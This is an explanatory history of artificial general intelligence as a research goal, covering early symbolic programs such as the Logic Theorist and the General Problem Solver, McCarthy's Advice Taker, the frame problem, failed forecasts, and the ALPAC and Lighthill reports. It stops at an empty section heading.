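# The history of artificial general intelligence as a research goal, from early symbolic AI to Goertzel's surveys of 2007 and 2014

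## What the goal was, and the ideas needed to follow its history

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can learn and solve problems across many domains, including ones its makers did not prepare it for. The term also refers to research aimed at building it. The goal goes back to the 1950s, but the term came into regular use only in the 2000s, after a small group of researchers had concluded that "artificial intelligence" no longer described what they were trying to do.

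This is odd, because the field's founders wanted much the same thing. In August 1955, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues asked for a two-month, ten-person study in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. They conjectured that every feature of intelligence could in principle be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted machines to use language, form abstractions, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves. They expected a significant advance on at least one of these in a single summer.

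Fifty years later, Pennachin and Goertzel wrote in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* that nearly everyone in the field now worked on programs for one specialised area, such as chess, medical diagnosis or algebra. General intelligence, they wrote, had acquired "a bit of a bad reputation", as if it were a perpetual motion machine. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Wang, 2007), an online introduction that the AGI researcher Pei Wang has maintained since 2007, places the turn to special-purpose work in the 1970s and 1980s and attributes it partly to the difficulty of the original problem. Wang adds that many AGI researchers see AGI as the original AI, with the G added to distinguish it from the work that had taken over the label. Wang is one of these researchers, so this is the dissenters' account, but the Dartmouth proposal largely supports it.

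### General and narrow

A program built only to play chess may beat every human player, but it cannot cook or read a contract, and more practice at chess will not teach it to. A person who has never seen a chessboard can learn the rules in an afternoon, learn to cook over a few months and study law over a few years. Some of what helps with one of these, such as reading instructions, planning ahead and noticing mistakes, carries over to the others. The person has general intelligence, whereas the chess program is narrow AI, a system built for one task or domain. Goertzel (2007) believed he had picked up the term "narrow AI" from the futurist Ray Kurzweil.

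A practical way to tell a narrow system from a general one is to change the task slightly. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (Goertzel, 2023) describes narrow systems as ones that people usually have to reprogram or reconfigure before they work well again. If two columns are added to a chessboard, a human player will adapt, but a programmer will probably have to change the code of a traditional chess program.

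Learning therefore matters as much to the idea as range does. *Essentials of general intelligence* (Voss, 2002) defined general intelligence as the skills that give a system "the ability to learn anything". Wang and Goertzel's definition included the ability to generalise to fundamentally new areas. A system could meet either definition without already being able to do everything. Wang and Goertzel had explained in 2007, in a passage that Wang quotes, that they meant the potential to solve any problem in any domain "given proper experience".

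People fall somewhat short of that standard. Pennachin and Goertzel observe that much of human intelligence is specialised for things that mattered in evolution, such as vision, movement and social life. Most people estimate probabilities badly in the abstract, but much better when the same problem involves a familiar social situation. They can work through the abstract version with mathematics, but slowly. Human intelligence is therefore general, but its generality is uneven and often takes a lot of effort to use.

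### Some technical terms

Symbolic AI dominated the early decades. A symbolic program represents facts as explicit symbols and manipulates them by rules. For example, it might store the statement that the kettle is hot and a rule against touching hot things, then derive that it should not touch the kettle. Newell and Simon (1975) gave the standard account in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. In their account, symbols are physical patterns that combine into larger expressions, and the system has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy those expressions. They claimed that such a system has everything it needs for general intelligence.

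Heuristic search was the other main idea in their lecture. The Dartmouth proposers had already noted that one can attack a well-defined problem by trying every possible answer in order, but that this is inefficient. Pennachin and Goertzel mention the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which the solver must assign a different digit to each letter so that the sum is correct. There are 3,628,800 ways to assign ten digits to the ten letters. It is more efficient to start with the column that leaves the least choice. The second column from the left reads O + E = O, so E must be 0, or 9 if the column to its right carries a one, which rules out four fifths of the assignments. Starting where there is least choice is a heuristic, a rule of thumb for picking promising steps. Heuristic search uses such rules to find a way through a space of possibilities too large to explore in full.

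In machine learning, the programmer writes a procedure that adjusts the program using data, rather than writing the rules for a task directly. To filter junk mail this way, the programmer supplies thousands of messages with the junk already marked, and the procedure finds patterns that separate junk from other mail. A neural network is one kind of system that can learn like this. It consists of simple connected units, each of which combines the signals it receives and passes on a result. Training changes the strengths of the connections. The Dartmouth proposal already had a heading for "neuron nets", where the question was how to arrange artificial neurons so that they form concepts.

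A cognitive architecture is a fixed design of memories and processes meant to support all of a mind's abilities. Researchers build particular agents on top of it. Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016), in *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, estimated that there were around three hundred such designs and examined 84 of them. Some are symbolic, while others, called emergent or connectionist, rely on networks of simple units. Most architectures begun since 2000 combine the two approaches, in large part because symbolic ones plan and reason well but cope less well with perception and a changing environment. Only a few of the 84 explicitly pursued AGI.

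The g factor comes from psychology. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single underlying quantity, g, to explain this. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), one factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in scores on a set of tests. The pattern is well established, but researchers still dispute whether g is a real mental capacity or only a convenient summary of many overlapping abilities.

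Goertzel recalls that the name AGI appealed partly because it echoed this idea, but the meaning of "general" had changed. As Krakauer points out, g concerns correlations between abilities, not simply how many abilities there are. It comes from comparing people, whereas the G in AGI refers to the range of abilities within a single system. Krakauer also looked for a g among large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text. Across 19 models and five tests, one factor accounted for 90 percent of the variation. Krakauer acknowledges that some of this may only reflect later models being better at everything. Even a perfect correlation across the five tests would not show that any of the models could learn a sixth kind of task.

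### Breadth and level

Breadth of ability and level of ability are different dimensions. A pocket calculator can multiply 317 by 913 faster and more reliably than almost anyone, but it can do almost nothing else. A ten-year-old is unimpressive at most things but can learn an enormous range of them. Many arguments about AI go wrong by treating evidence about one dimension as evidence about the other. For example, beating the world chess champion shows that a machine plays chess at a very high level, but not that it has any breadth of ability.

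"Human-level AI" strictly means AI that matches people's abilities, but many writers use it interchangeably with AGI. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) objects to this, arguing that humans are not general intelligences. Goertzel objects to the term on more practical grounds. Computers already far exceed people at arithmetic, so a machine that matched people at everything else would already be vastly superhuman in some respects. Goertzel prefers "human-capable" for a general system that is at least as good as people in every significant respect, even if it is far better in some.

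Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind, turned the two dimensions into a grid. A few of its rows are enough to show the idea, with the systems placed as they stood in September 2023:

| Performance | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Calculator software | Human workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT and similar language models |
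| Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine | None yet |
| Superhuman: better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures; the chess program Stockfish | None yet |

Morris and colleagues put the calculator in the "No AI" row because they do not count it as AI, even though it outperforms nearly everyone at its one task. They use performance only to sort systems in the rows below.

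A more serious difficulty is that the grid has only two columns. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel reject this two-way division and propose five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied those tasks are. This seems right as far as it goes. Most of the interesting machines are more general than a calculator but less general than a person, and a history with only two categories could not place them.

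Counting tasks, however, does not measure learning. A system that combined a thousand narrow programs would have a broad range, but it would not acquire new skills. Goertzel made a related point about the language models of 2023. He called them "closed-scope" because they had a broader range than any individual person but, in his view, could not get far beyond what their training text covered. Whether or not this was accurate, a system's current range is distinct from its capacity to extend that range.

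Recent definitions tend to require both breadth and a certain level of ability. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose testing systems on ten mental faculties, including memory, attention and social cognition, and comparing each result with the scores of a sample of adults. This produces a profile of strengths and weaknesses, which describes a machine with uneven abilities better than a single number could. The definition that Burnell and colleagues quote from the 2007 book *Artificial General Intelligence* emphasizes solving a variety of problems in a variety of contexts and learning to solve new ones, and it sets no human score to beat.

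### Goertzel and the two surveys

Ben Goertzel, who edited that book with Cassio Pennachin, did more than anyone to organise the revival. *Goertzel CV May 2021* (Goertzel, 2021) lists a 1989 doctorate in mathematics from Temple University, followed by several years of university teaching in the United States, New Zealand and Australia. From 1997 to 2001 he was chief technology officer of Webmind, a New York company where he managed more than 80 scientists and engineers. He then ran Novamente, an AI company, and founded the open-source OpenCog project and SingularityNET, a blockchain-based platform for AI services. He also chaired the 2006 workshop on AGI and most of the conferences that followed.

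In a talk reproduced in *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), Goertzel recalled being surprised, in his late teens, by how well narrow AI worked. He could see why some researchers had begun to suspect that human intelligence was itself just "a grab bag of narrow tricks".

Much of the material for this history comes from two of Goertzel's surveys. The earlier one, with Pennachin as first author, is the introductory chapter of the 2007 book. It sorts past and current projects into eight broad approaches. Goertzel wrote the later one, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2014), alone. It is a 48-page article in the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* that reviews definitions of the goal, designs for reaching it and ways of measuring progress.

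Both surveys are insiders' accounts. Pennachin and Goertzel were building their own system, the Novamente AI Engine, and wrote that they thought its approach had an excellent chance of success. The Artificial General Intelligence Society, which Goertzel was chairing by 2021, published the 2014 article. These ties are a reason for more caution about the surveys' judgements of rival approaches, but not about their record of who tried what.

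### Timeline, 1950 to 2014

Sources differ on the book's publication year. Wang gives 2006, Goertzel's 2023 paper gives 2005, and Burnell and colleagues give 2007, the usual date. The dates for the General Problem Solver report and Newell's book come from the reference list of *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs* (2023).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1950 | Alan Turing proposes the "imitation game", in which a machine tries to pass for a human in written conversation |
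| 1955 | McCarthy and colleagues write the Dartmouth proposal; the summer project follows in 1956 |
| 1959 | Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon report on their General Problem Solver |
| 1970s–1980s | Mainstream AI turns to specialised problems |
| 1975 | Newell and Simon argue in their Turing Award lecture that symbol systems suffice for general intelligence; the text appears in print in 1976 |
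| Mid-1980s | Doug Lenat starts Cyc, an attempt to encode common-sense knowledge by hand |
| 1990 | Newell publishes *Unified Theories of Cognition* |
| 1997 | Mark Gubrud uses the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a paper on military technology |
| 2001 | Work begins on the book that will carry the phrase as its title |
| 2002 | Voss publishes a chapter from the forthcoming book online |
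| 2006 | About 40 researchers attend an AGI workshop in Bethesda, Maryland |
| 2007 | *Artificial General Intelligence* appears, with the survey by Pennachin and Goertzel |
| 2008 | The first AGI conference meets in Memphis, Tennessee |
| 2009 | AGI researchers launch their own journal |
| 2014 | Goertzel's second survey appears in that journal on 30 December |

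## General problem solving: the first programs and their limits, 1950 to 1976

Most of the researchers who wrote the first AI programs thought that people use much the same procedures to prove a theorem, play chess or plan a journey, and that a program built on those procedures would work on all of these problems too. John McCarthy, one of the Dartmouth proposers, thought instead that people should be able to tell a general machine facts about the world, and that the machine should work out for itself what to do with them. Programmers still use techniques from both approaches, but neither led to a general machine.

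### Turing and the Dartmouth proposal

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), the mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with the imitation game. He also explained why a single machine might be enough for every kind of task. With enough memory and the right program, a digital computer can imitate any machine that moves step by step between a finite number of states, so engineers can write a new program for each new job instead of designing a new machine.

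A computer can run both a chess program and a tax program, but somebody has to write each one, so this universality is not general intelligence. Turing suggested writing a fairly simple program that simulated a child's mind and then teaching it. He did not know whether to start with something abstract, such as chess, or to give a machine good sense organs and teach it English, so he recommended trying both. For the next twenty years, researchers mostly chose chess and similar abstract problems.

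Robin Gandy, a logician and friend of Turing, said Turing had intended the paper less as philosophy than as "propaganda", to persuade people that computers could behave intelligently. The Dartmouth proposal came closer to a research plan. McCarthy and his colleagues accepted that the computers of 1955 might be too slow and have too little memory to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but they thought the bigger obstacle was that people could not write programs that made full use of the machines. They speculated that much of human thought consists of manipulating words by rules of reasoning and conjecture. On that view, forming a generalisation means adding a new word and rules for using it.

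The 1955 Dartmouth proposal conjectured that a machine could simulate any precisely described feature of intelligence. Most early researchers drew from this a plan to describe the abilities themselves, which is harder to defend than the conjecture. A programmer can train a neural network to recognise faces by describing the training procedure precisely, without describing how anyone recognises a face.

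### The Logic Theorist

Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw had designed the Logic Theorist before the Dartmouth project met in 1956. The program searched for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic.

The program worked backwards from the theorem it had to prove. It first checked whether it could turn an axiom or an earlier theorem into the target by substitution. For example, one axiom states that "A or A" implies A. Replacing A with "not p" gives "not p or not p" implies "not p". Whitehead and Russell define "p implies q" as "not p or q", so the program could rewrite this as "if p implies not p, then not p", which is one of the theorems in the book, and this completes its proof.

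When substitution failed, the program looked for a known theorem of the form "X implies the target" and tried to prove X instead. It could also prove that A implies C by finding a theorem that A implies B and then trying to prove that B implies C. Each step might produce several new problems, and each of those several more, so the program was searching a branching tree.

Before Shaw got the program running on a computer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, Simon gave cards to his family and some graduate students and had each person act out one component. On the computer, it proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the book. According to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*, the program's proof of theorem 2.85 was new and better than the original. In most of the 14 failures, the program ran out of time or memory.

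By 1960 a program built specifically for this branch of logic had proved all of the book's theorems in it, more than 200, in well under an hour. It was better at proving these theorems, but Newell and Simon wanted a method that people use and that would carry over to other problems. They also had some grounds for thinking that heuristics would matter in harder kinds of logic. As they recalled in 1975, the builders of other theorem provers had resisted heuristics that lacked a mathematical guarantee, but their programs kept failing because the searches were too large. Many of the heuristics the builders eventually adopted resembled ones from general problem solving.

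### The General Problem Solver

The Logic Theorist's methods applied only to logic. In the General Problem Solver (GPS), Newell, Shaw and Simon separated the method from the subject matter. They took many of GPS's basic mechanisms from transcripts of people thinking aloud as they worked on problems.

GPS represented a problem as a set of states and a set of operators. A state is a description of how things stand at one moment. An operator is an action that turns one state into another, and, as Anderson (1993) explains, one can define it by what must be true before it applies and what change it makes. GPS then followed a cycle:

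1. Compare the current state with the goal and find the differences.
2. Pick the most important difference.
3. Look up an operator that reduces that difference.
4. If the operator's preconditions hold, apply it. If they do not, make them a subgoal and go back to step 1.

Newell and Simon called this means-ends analysis. It allows steps that do not make the current state look more like the goal. A person who wants to get to the airport may first have to walk in the wrong direction to fetch the car keys. GPS could find such steps because it made an unmet precondition a new goal.

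The Tower of Hanoi shows how the cycle works. The puzzle has three pegs, A, B and C, and three discs of different sizes stacked on A with the largest at the bottom. The player has to get the whole stack to C, moving one disc at a time and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

At the start all three discs are on the wrong peg. Suppose that GPS treats the position of the largest disc as the most important difference. It selects the operator that moves this disc from A to C, whose precondition is that the other two discs are on B. Getting them there becomes the subgoal. The medium disc is the larger of the two, so GPS selects the operator that moves it from A to B. The precondition for this move is that the small disc is neither on top of the medium one nor on B. The small disc must therefore go to C. Nothing prevents that move, and it is the first one GPS makes.

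| Move | Purpose |
|---|---|
| 1. Small disc, A to C | Frees the medium disc and leaves B empty for it |
| 2. Medium disc, A to B | Uncovers the large disc |
| 3. Small disc, C to B | Clears C for the large disc |
| 4. Large disc, A to C | Removes the most important difference |
| 5. Small disc, B to A | Frees the medium disc again |
| 6. Medium disc, B to C | Removes the next difference |
| 7. Small disc, A to C | Removes the last difference |

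The General Problem Solver (GPS) needs at least seven moves to solve the three-disc Tower of Hanoi. The first move puts the small disc on its final peg, and the third has to take it off again. A program that could not undo apparent progress would get stuck there.

### What people had to supply

The four-step cycle is general in the sense that it contains nothing about discs or pegs. The University of Texas' *General Problem Solver (GPS)* describes the aim as solving problems in a new area "given domain-specific knowledge about that area". The difficulty is that this knowledge included a lot.

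To set up the Tower of Hanoi for GPS, someone had to define a state as a list of which disc was on which peg, write the operators and their preconditions, list the differences that mattered, and match each difference to the operators that might reduce it. They also had to put the differences in order. This order supplied much of the solution, because somebody who knows that the largest disc should come first has already understood most of the puzzle. If the small disc came first, GPS would put it on C, remove it so that the medium disc could get there, put it back, and then have to clear both away for the large disc.

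People had to do all this again for each new kind of problem. By 1969 George Ernst and Newell had prepared a version of GPS for eleven of them, including symbolic integration, the missionaries-and-cannibals puzzle and the parsing of simple sentences. The program kept nothing from one problem to use on the next, so it did not improve with practice. Its designers had noticed this early and wrote a report on it, *A Variety of Intelligent Learning in a General Problem Solver* (Newell and Simon, 1959), but users of GPS went on supplying the differences and their order by hand.

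GPS was therefore a single method that people could prepare for many problems, not AGI in the sense of a system that can learn to solve problems its makers did not prepare it for. This improved on writing a separate program for each puzzle, and it made clear what remained to be done. Newell and Simon said in 1975 that how a system could construct its own problem space, meaning the states and operators that suit a new situation, was still "very much on the frontier" of research. According to the National Academy of Sciences' memoir *Allen Newell* (2024), Newell increasingly worked on the limitations that kept these early programs from becoming a wholly general theory of the mind.

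### Combinatorial explosion

Even with a good representation, search has a problem of scale called combinatorial explosion. If each state leads to B new ones and the solution is D steps away, there are B to the power D sequences to consider. Suppose there are 10 possible moves at every step and a computer can check a million sequences a second. The computer can check every sequence in one second if the solution is 6 steps away, but it needs more than 11 days at 12 steps and more than 30,000 years at 18.

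A heuristic that rules out half of the moves at each step cuts the time for the 12-step problem to about four minutes, but a 24-step problem would still take nearly 1,900 years. Newell and Simon wrote that selectivity of this kind usually only postpones the explosion.

They had good evidence that people handle it differently. Chess programs of the period sometimes searched a million branches or more to choose a move, whereas grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred. Studies of chess masters suggested that much of their skill lay in recognising about 50,000 patterns, each of which suggested what to do. Masters therefore did not need to search moves that a pattern had already ruled out.

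This was hard to reconcile with the idea that generality comes from method. Newell and Simon called techniques such as means-ends analysis "weak methods", used when a system does not know enough about a problem to avoid searching. These methods work in many domains because they assume little about any of them, but this also leaves them little information for narrowing the search. By 1975 Newell and Simon thought that any system able to match human experts at tasks like chess would probably need very large stores of knowledge.

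### McCarthy's Advice Taker

McCarthy had made knowledge central from the beginning. In *Programs with Common Sense*, a 1958 conference paper, he proposed a program called the Advice Taker. People would give it facts and goals as sentences in formal logic, and it would deduce what to do. They could improve its behaviour by telling it more, without knowing how it worked inside.

McCarthy's example was a trip to the airport. The program receives the facts that the traveller is at a desk, that the desk and the car are at home, and that the home and the airport are in the same county. It also receives the general facts that a person can walk around a home and drive around a county. Given the goal of being at the airport, it should deduce that the traveller ought to walk to the car and then drive to the airport.

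The Advice Taker would use the same deductive procedure for airports, cookery or law, and only the sentences it was given would differ. GPS needed a programmer to set up each new area, but in principle anyone who could state the facts could extend the Advice Taker. McCarthy argued that a program had to be capable of being told something before it could learn it for itself.

At the conference the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel objected that the conclusion did not follow from the premises, since a taxi might be cheaper or the traveller might decide to cancel the flight. The program could take taxis into account if somebody told it about them, but in ordinary logic adding a premise never cancels a conclusion. If the program has validly deduced that driving will get the traveller to the airport, telling it that the car has a flat tyre will not remove that deduction. Common sense depends on conclusions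 that hold by default but can be withdrawn when new information arrives, and McCarthy and others later had to invent new forms of logic to handle them.

The Advice Taker also faced combinatorial explosion. A program with a hundred thousand facts can combine them in an enormous number of ways, and nearly all of those combinations are useless for a given problem, such as planning a trip to the airport. McCarthy never built a complete version.

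### The frame problem

McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described another difficulty with this approach in 1969. Suppose a robot is in a room with a red block on a table and a lamp that is on. A rule states that if the robot pushes the block off the table, the block will be on the floor. Even a child would know that the block is still red and the lamp is still on after the robot pushes the block, but neither conclusion follows logically from the rule, which only covers where the block is.

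The frame problem is how to represent what an action leaves unchanged without listing it all. Such a list would include one statement that pushing a block does not change its colour, another that it does not switch off lamps, and so on. With 100 possible actions and 500 facts that might change, this could take nearly 50,000 statements, because each action leaves most facts unchanged.

GPS avoided the problem in small puzzles. When it moved a disc, it changed that disc's position in its description of the state and kept the rest. In a planning program for their robot Shakey, researchers at the Stanford Research Institute similarly treated anything that an action's description did not mention as unchanged. In *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a *Life* magazine article that misspells the robot's name, Brad Darrach described watching Shakey find a block on a platform it could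 not climb, push a ramp into position, roll up it and nudge the block off.

The rule works if people have listed everything that each action changes. They can do this for a room with a few blocks and a ramp. In a kitchen, moving a tray also moves the cups on it, and a cup that is too full spills on the carpet. Logicians have since found compact ways to state that things stay the same by default, which largely solves the problem as McCarthy and Hayes posed it. But people still have to describe the direct and indirect effects of each action, and outside a laboratory there is no obvious end to them.

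### The physical symbol system hypothesis

Despite these difficulties, Newell and Simon hypothesized in their 1975 lecture that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They believed that the work of the previous twenty years supported this claim.

They used "sufficient" to mean that any large enough symbol system could be organised to show general intelligence, and "necessary" to mean that anything with general intelligence, including a person, would turn out on analysis to be a symbol system. They set the standard for general intelligence at the scope of human action. The system had to be able to act in ways that served its ends and suited its surroundings in any real situation, within some limits of speed and complexity.

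The symbols also had to stand for something. In their definition, an expression designates an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. When an expression designates a process, the system can carry out that process.

Newell and Simon compared the hypothesis to the germ theory of disease. It was a broad claim about what kind of thing to look for, and evidence could show it to be false. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

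1. Symbol-manipulating programs already act intelligently in many domains. The range of domains is growing, and no limit has appeared.
2. Programs of this kind can model how people solve problems, remember things and form concepts.
3. No rival theory is specific enough to compete. Neither behaviourism nor Gestalt psychology has shown that its mechanisms could produce intelligent behaviour in complex tasks.
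4. Symbol systems are therefore probably both enough for general intelligence and required for it.

The weakest part of the case for sufficiency is the step from success in many domains to general intelligence. Researchers had designed each program for its domain or prepared the domain for the program, so even a hundred successes would not show that one system could take on an unfamiliar task by itself. Newell and Simon could point out that researchers had begun to find mechanisms common to many programs, and that GPS had successors such as the programming system PLANNER. They could also say that the hypothesis requires only that a suitable way of organising a symbol system exists, even if nobody has found it. But then no failure could refute the hypothesis, because any failure could be blamed on poor organisation.

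Sufficiency may also be too easy to satisfy. A symbol system is a universal computer, so if a brain's workings are computable, some symbol system can simulate them neuron by neuron. Newell and Simon insisted that they were claiming more, that intelligence itself has a symbolic architecture. But the simulated brain would be a symbol system with general intelligence even if nothing in the neurons corresponded to a symbol, so the distinctive part of the hypothesis is the claim of necessity.

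The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked that claim in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), arguing that skilled people mostly do not follow rules. In his view, they see what matters in a situation because they have bodies, habits and a culture, and any rules for deciding what is relevant would need further rules for when to apply them. One reply is that people might follow rules without being aware of it. Another is that a symbol system can store patterns as well as rules, like the 50,000 patterns that Newell and Simon attributed to chess masters. Newell and Simon also thought that critics needed to offer an alternative mechanism, and Dreyfus did not have a detailed one. Neural networks later provided one, since they can learn what is relevant without anyone writing the rules.

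John Searle's 1980 objection is instead to what he called strong AI, the claim that a suitably programmed computer has a mind. Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room and following a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters so well that people outside take the replies for those of a native speaker. The person still does not understand Chinese, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. A common reply is that the room as a whole understands Chinese, even though the person does not. The dispute hardly matters for Newell and Simon's hypothesis, because they defined general intelligence by what a system can do, and a room that could respond appropriately in any real situation would meet their definition.

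The claim that symbol systems are necessary for general intelligence has held up worst. The third premise described the state of psychology in 1975 and has gone out of date. Large language models now handle a far wider range of tasks than any hand-built symbolic program did, and they store what they have learned as connection strengths, without anyone writing in facts and rules. Newell and Simon's claim was about how intelligence is organised, so the fact that these models run on digital computers does little to support it. A better defence is that training may lead a network to form something like symbol structures, though how far this happens is still an open question.

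### The founders' forecasts

In 1975, Newell and Simon counted few programs that performed at an expert level. The best known were a checkers program and the chemistry program DENDRAL. Chess programs played at the level of competent amateurs, and no program that had to see, hear or move around came close to human ability.

Simon and Newell had expected much more. On 14 November 1957, Simon gave a talk at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh, which the two had written together and published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). He said that there were already machines in the world "that think, that learn, and that create", and that in a "visible future", to which he gave no date, they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He also made four forecasts for the next ten years. Simon made a broader forecast in his 1965 book,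 *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, and Darrach attributed another to Marvin Minsky in 1970.

| Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1958: a digital computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competing | 1967 | Thirty years late: IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| 1958: a computer will discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem | 1967 | Decades late: in 1996 a program settled the Robbins problem, an algebra question from the 1930s, and AI has since proved far more important theorems |
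| 1958: a computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | 1967 | Missed by any ordinary reading, though it depends on which critics one asks |
| 1958: psychologists will express most of their theories as computer programs, or as qualitative descriptions of what such programs are like | 1967 | Partly right for the study of thinking and memory, but not for psychology as a whole |
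| 1965: machines will be capable of doing any work a man can do | 1985 | Missed |
| 1970: there will be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being | 1973 to 1978 | Missed |

The 1958 list of predictions is usually considered far too optimistic. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think Learn and Create Arrived* (2020) suggests that experts excited by progress in their field may tend to understate its difficulties. Simon defended the predictions in an email exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), calling them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and saying that in the same position he would make them again for the same reasons.

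Simon has a point about the direction of progress, but the dates in the forecasts were wrong. The way the chess forecast came true also counts against the theory behind it. In 1975 Newell and Simon thought that experience had made brute-force search a much less promising route to good chess, yet Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second. It had a great deal of chess knowledge built in, but it did not play by searching a hundred well-chosen branches, as a grandmaster does, and it could do nothing but play chess.

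In 1970, Darrach quoted Minsky as expecting, "in from three to eight years", a machine that could read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight, and that would then educate itself to genius level within months. Minsky later said he was misquoted. The article is not very reliable, since it calls Alan Turing "Ronald" and reports that Shakey, with the right equipment and instructions, could explore the moon for months without help from Earth. But Darrach also put the forecast to other AI researchers. Many thought the timetable somewhat wishful, and a common response was "give us 15 years", which would have meant 1985, the same year as in Simon's forecast.

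## Why most AI research turned to specialised problems

Minsky, if Darrach quoted him correctly, predicted that a machine with average human intelligence would be built between 1973 and 1978. During those years most AI researchers were turning instead to programs that each did a single task, such as working out the structure of a molecule or choosing an antibiotic.

The Stanford group that did most to promote specialised programs began its first one in 1965, and its programs worked better than the general ones. Governments also became less willing to pay for research without a practical use. Histories of the field often explain the turn to specialised problems by this change in funding, but the Stanford work began before any of the well-known cuts. Later, shared test sets and a fear of looking foolish also led researchers to specialise.

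### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

American agencies spent about $20 million on machine translation and closely related work in the decade to 1966, largely because they wanted to read Soviet science. The Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation asked a committee, ALPAC, led by John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, for advice on this work. The committee concluded in its report, *Language and Machines* (1966), that no machine had usefully translated general scientific text without human editing, and that none was likely to do so soon.

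The committee printed samples from four systems that had translated the same Russian article on space biology. Russian for guinea pigs is literally "sea piglets", and one system produced "the maritime piglets". Two others printed "onion/bow" in a list of seeds, because Russian has the same word for both. Anyone who knows what a seed is would choose "onion", but the programs had only dictionaries and grammar. Victor Yngve, who worked on translation at MIT, wrote that the field had reached a "semantic barrier" and that machines would have to understand a text to translate it adequately.

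In a reading test on physics texts, people scored 29 percent lower on comprehension and read 21 percent more slowly with raw machine output than with a human translation. Human editing improved the output but removed the cost advantage. The Air Force paid $36 per 1,000 Russian words for edited machine translation, while outside contractors charged $33 for human translation. There was no shortage of translators either. One government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month.

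A more modest use of computers did better. The German armed forces' translation agency had a program that printed a glossary of a document's technical terms in order of appearance. In a small trial with four translators, those without the glossary took 66 percent longer on average, and those with it made a third fewer errors.

In *Machine Translation Resurrected*, Lehmann blames the committee for an abrupt end to funding. However, Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that the agencies had already been losing faith and cutting their spending for four or five years, so the report probably sped up an existing decline. The committee had not wanted to end research on language. An accompanying letter recommended $2.5 to $3 million a year for computational linguistics, and Hutchins (1996) notes that people now often forget or misunderstand the report's contents. The report did separate the scientific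 study of language from the building of useful tools, and it left little room for projects that promised tools but produced mostly scientific results.

### The Lighthill report

In Britain, James Lighthill reached a similar judgement about AI as a whole. The Science Research Council had asked Lighthill, a mathematician known for his work on fluid dynamics, for an outsider's view of the field. It published his survey with comments from four other scientists in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

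Lighthill divided AI into three kinds of work. Advanced automation was meant to replace people at particular jobs, and computer models of the nervous system were meant to explain brains and behaviour. He called the work between them "building robots", meaning any machine or program that imitated human abilities without doing a useful job, such as a program that solved puzzles or stacked imaginary blocks. He thought this work could be justified mainly by what it contributed to the other two.

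His case against it ran as follows:

1. Programs in every part of AI had succeeded only where people had built in a great deal of knowledge about the problem.
2. General methods that did without such knowledge failed because of the combinatorial explosion, and faster computers would not rescue them.
3. The work on robots had therefore neither produced general methods nor done much for automation or brain science.
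4. Without it, automation and brain modelling had little in common, so AI was not really one field.

Lighthill found a general-purpose program "as remote as ever" and expected AI to break up over the next 25 years, as each part moved closer to the subject it served. He discussed at length an apparent counterexample, Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, which could discuss and rearrange blocks on a simulated table in ordinary English. Lighthill admired the program, but noted that it needed a large computer and very sophisticated programming to converse about the table, and that it did so slowly. Winograd later said that he had carefully scripted the famous dialogue and that the program was never reliable, even when limited to the simulated blocks.

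The psychologist Stuart Sutherland replied that the middle category had its own aim, to find the general principles behind intelligent behaviour. McCarthy made the same complaint in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He thought AI's main scientific task was to study the structure of information and of problem solving, regardless of who or what solves the problem. For example, a chess player seems to need to look ahead "whether the apparatus is made of neurons or transistors".

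McCarthy also disputed some of Lighthill's examples. Lighthill had pointed out that conventional engineering could already land an aircraft automatically. McCarthy answered that those systems relied on radio signals and a runway guaranteed to be clear, and that landing on an unmarked dirt strip with potholes and perhaps cows would need AI. He added that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the start and had heuristics to reduce it.

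These replies deal well with the claim that general research had no purpose of its own, but they do much less to answer the first step of the argument. McCarthy agreed that programs needed detailed knowledge and that nobody had a fully general way to represent it. He also described the field as "only moderately successful" so far.

### What the report changed

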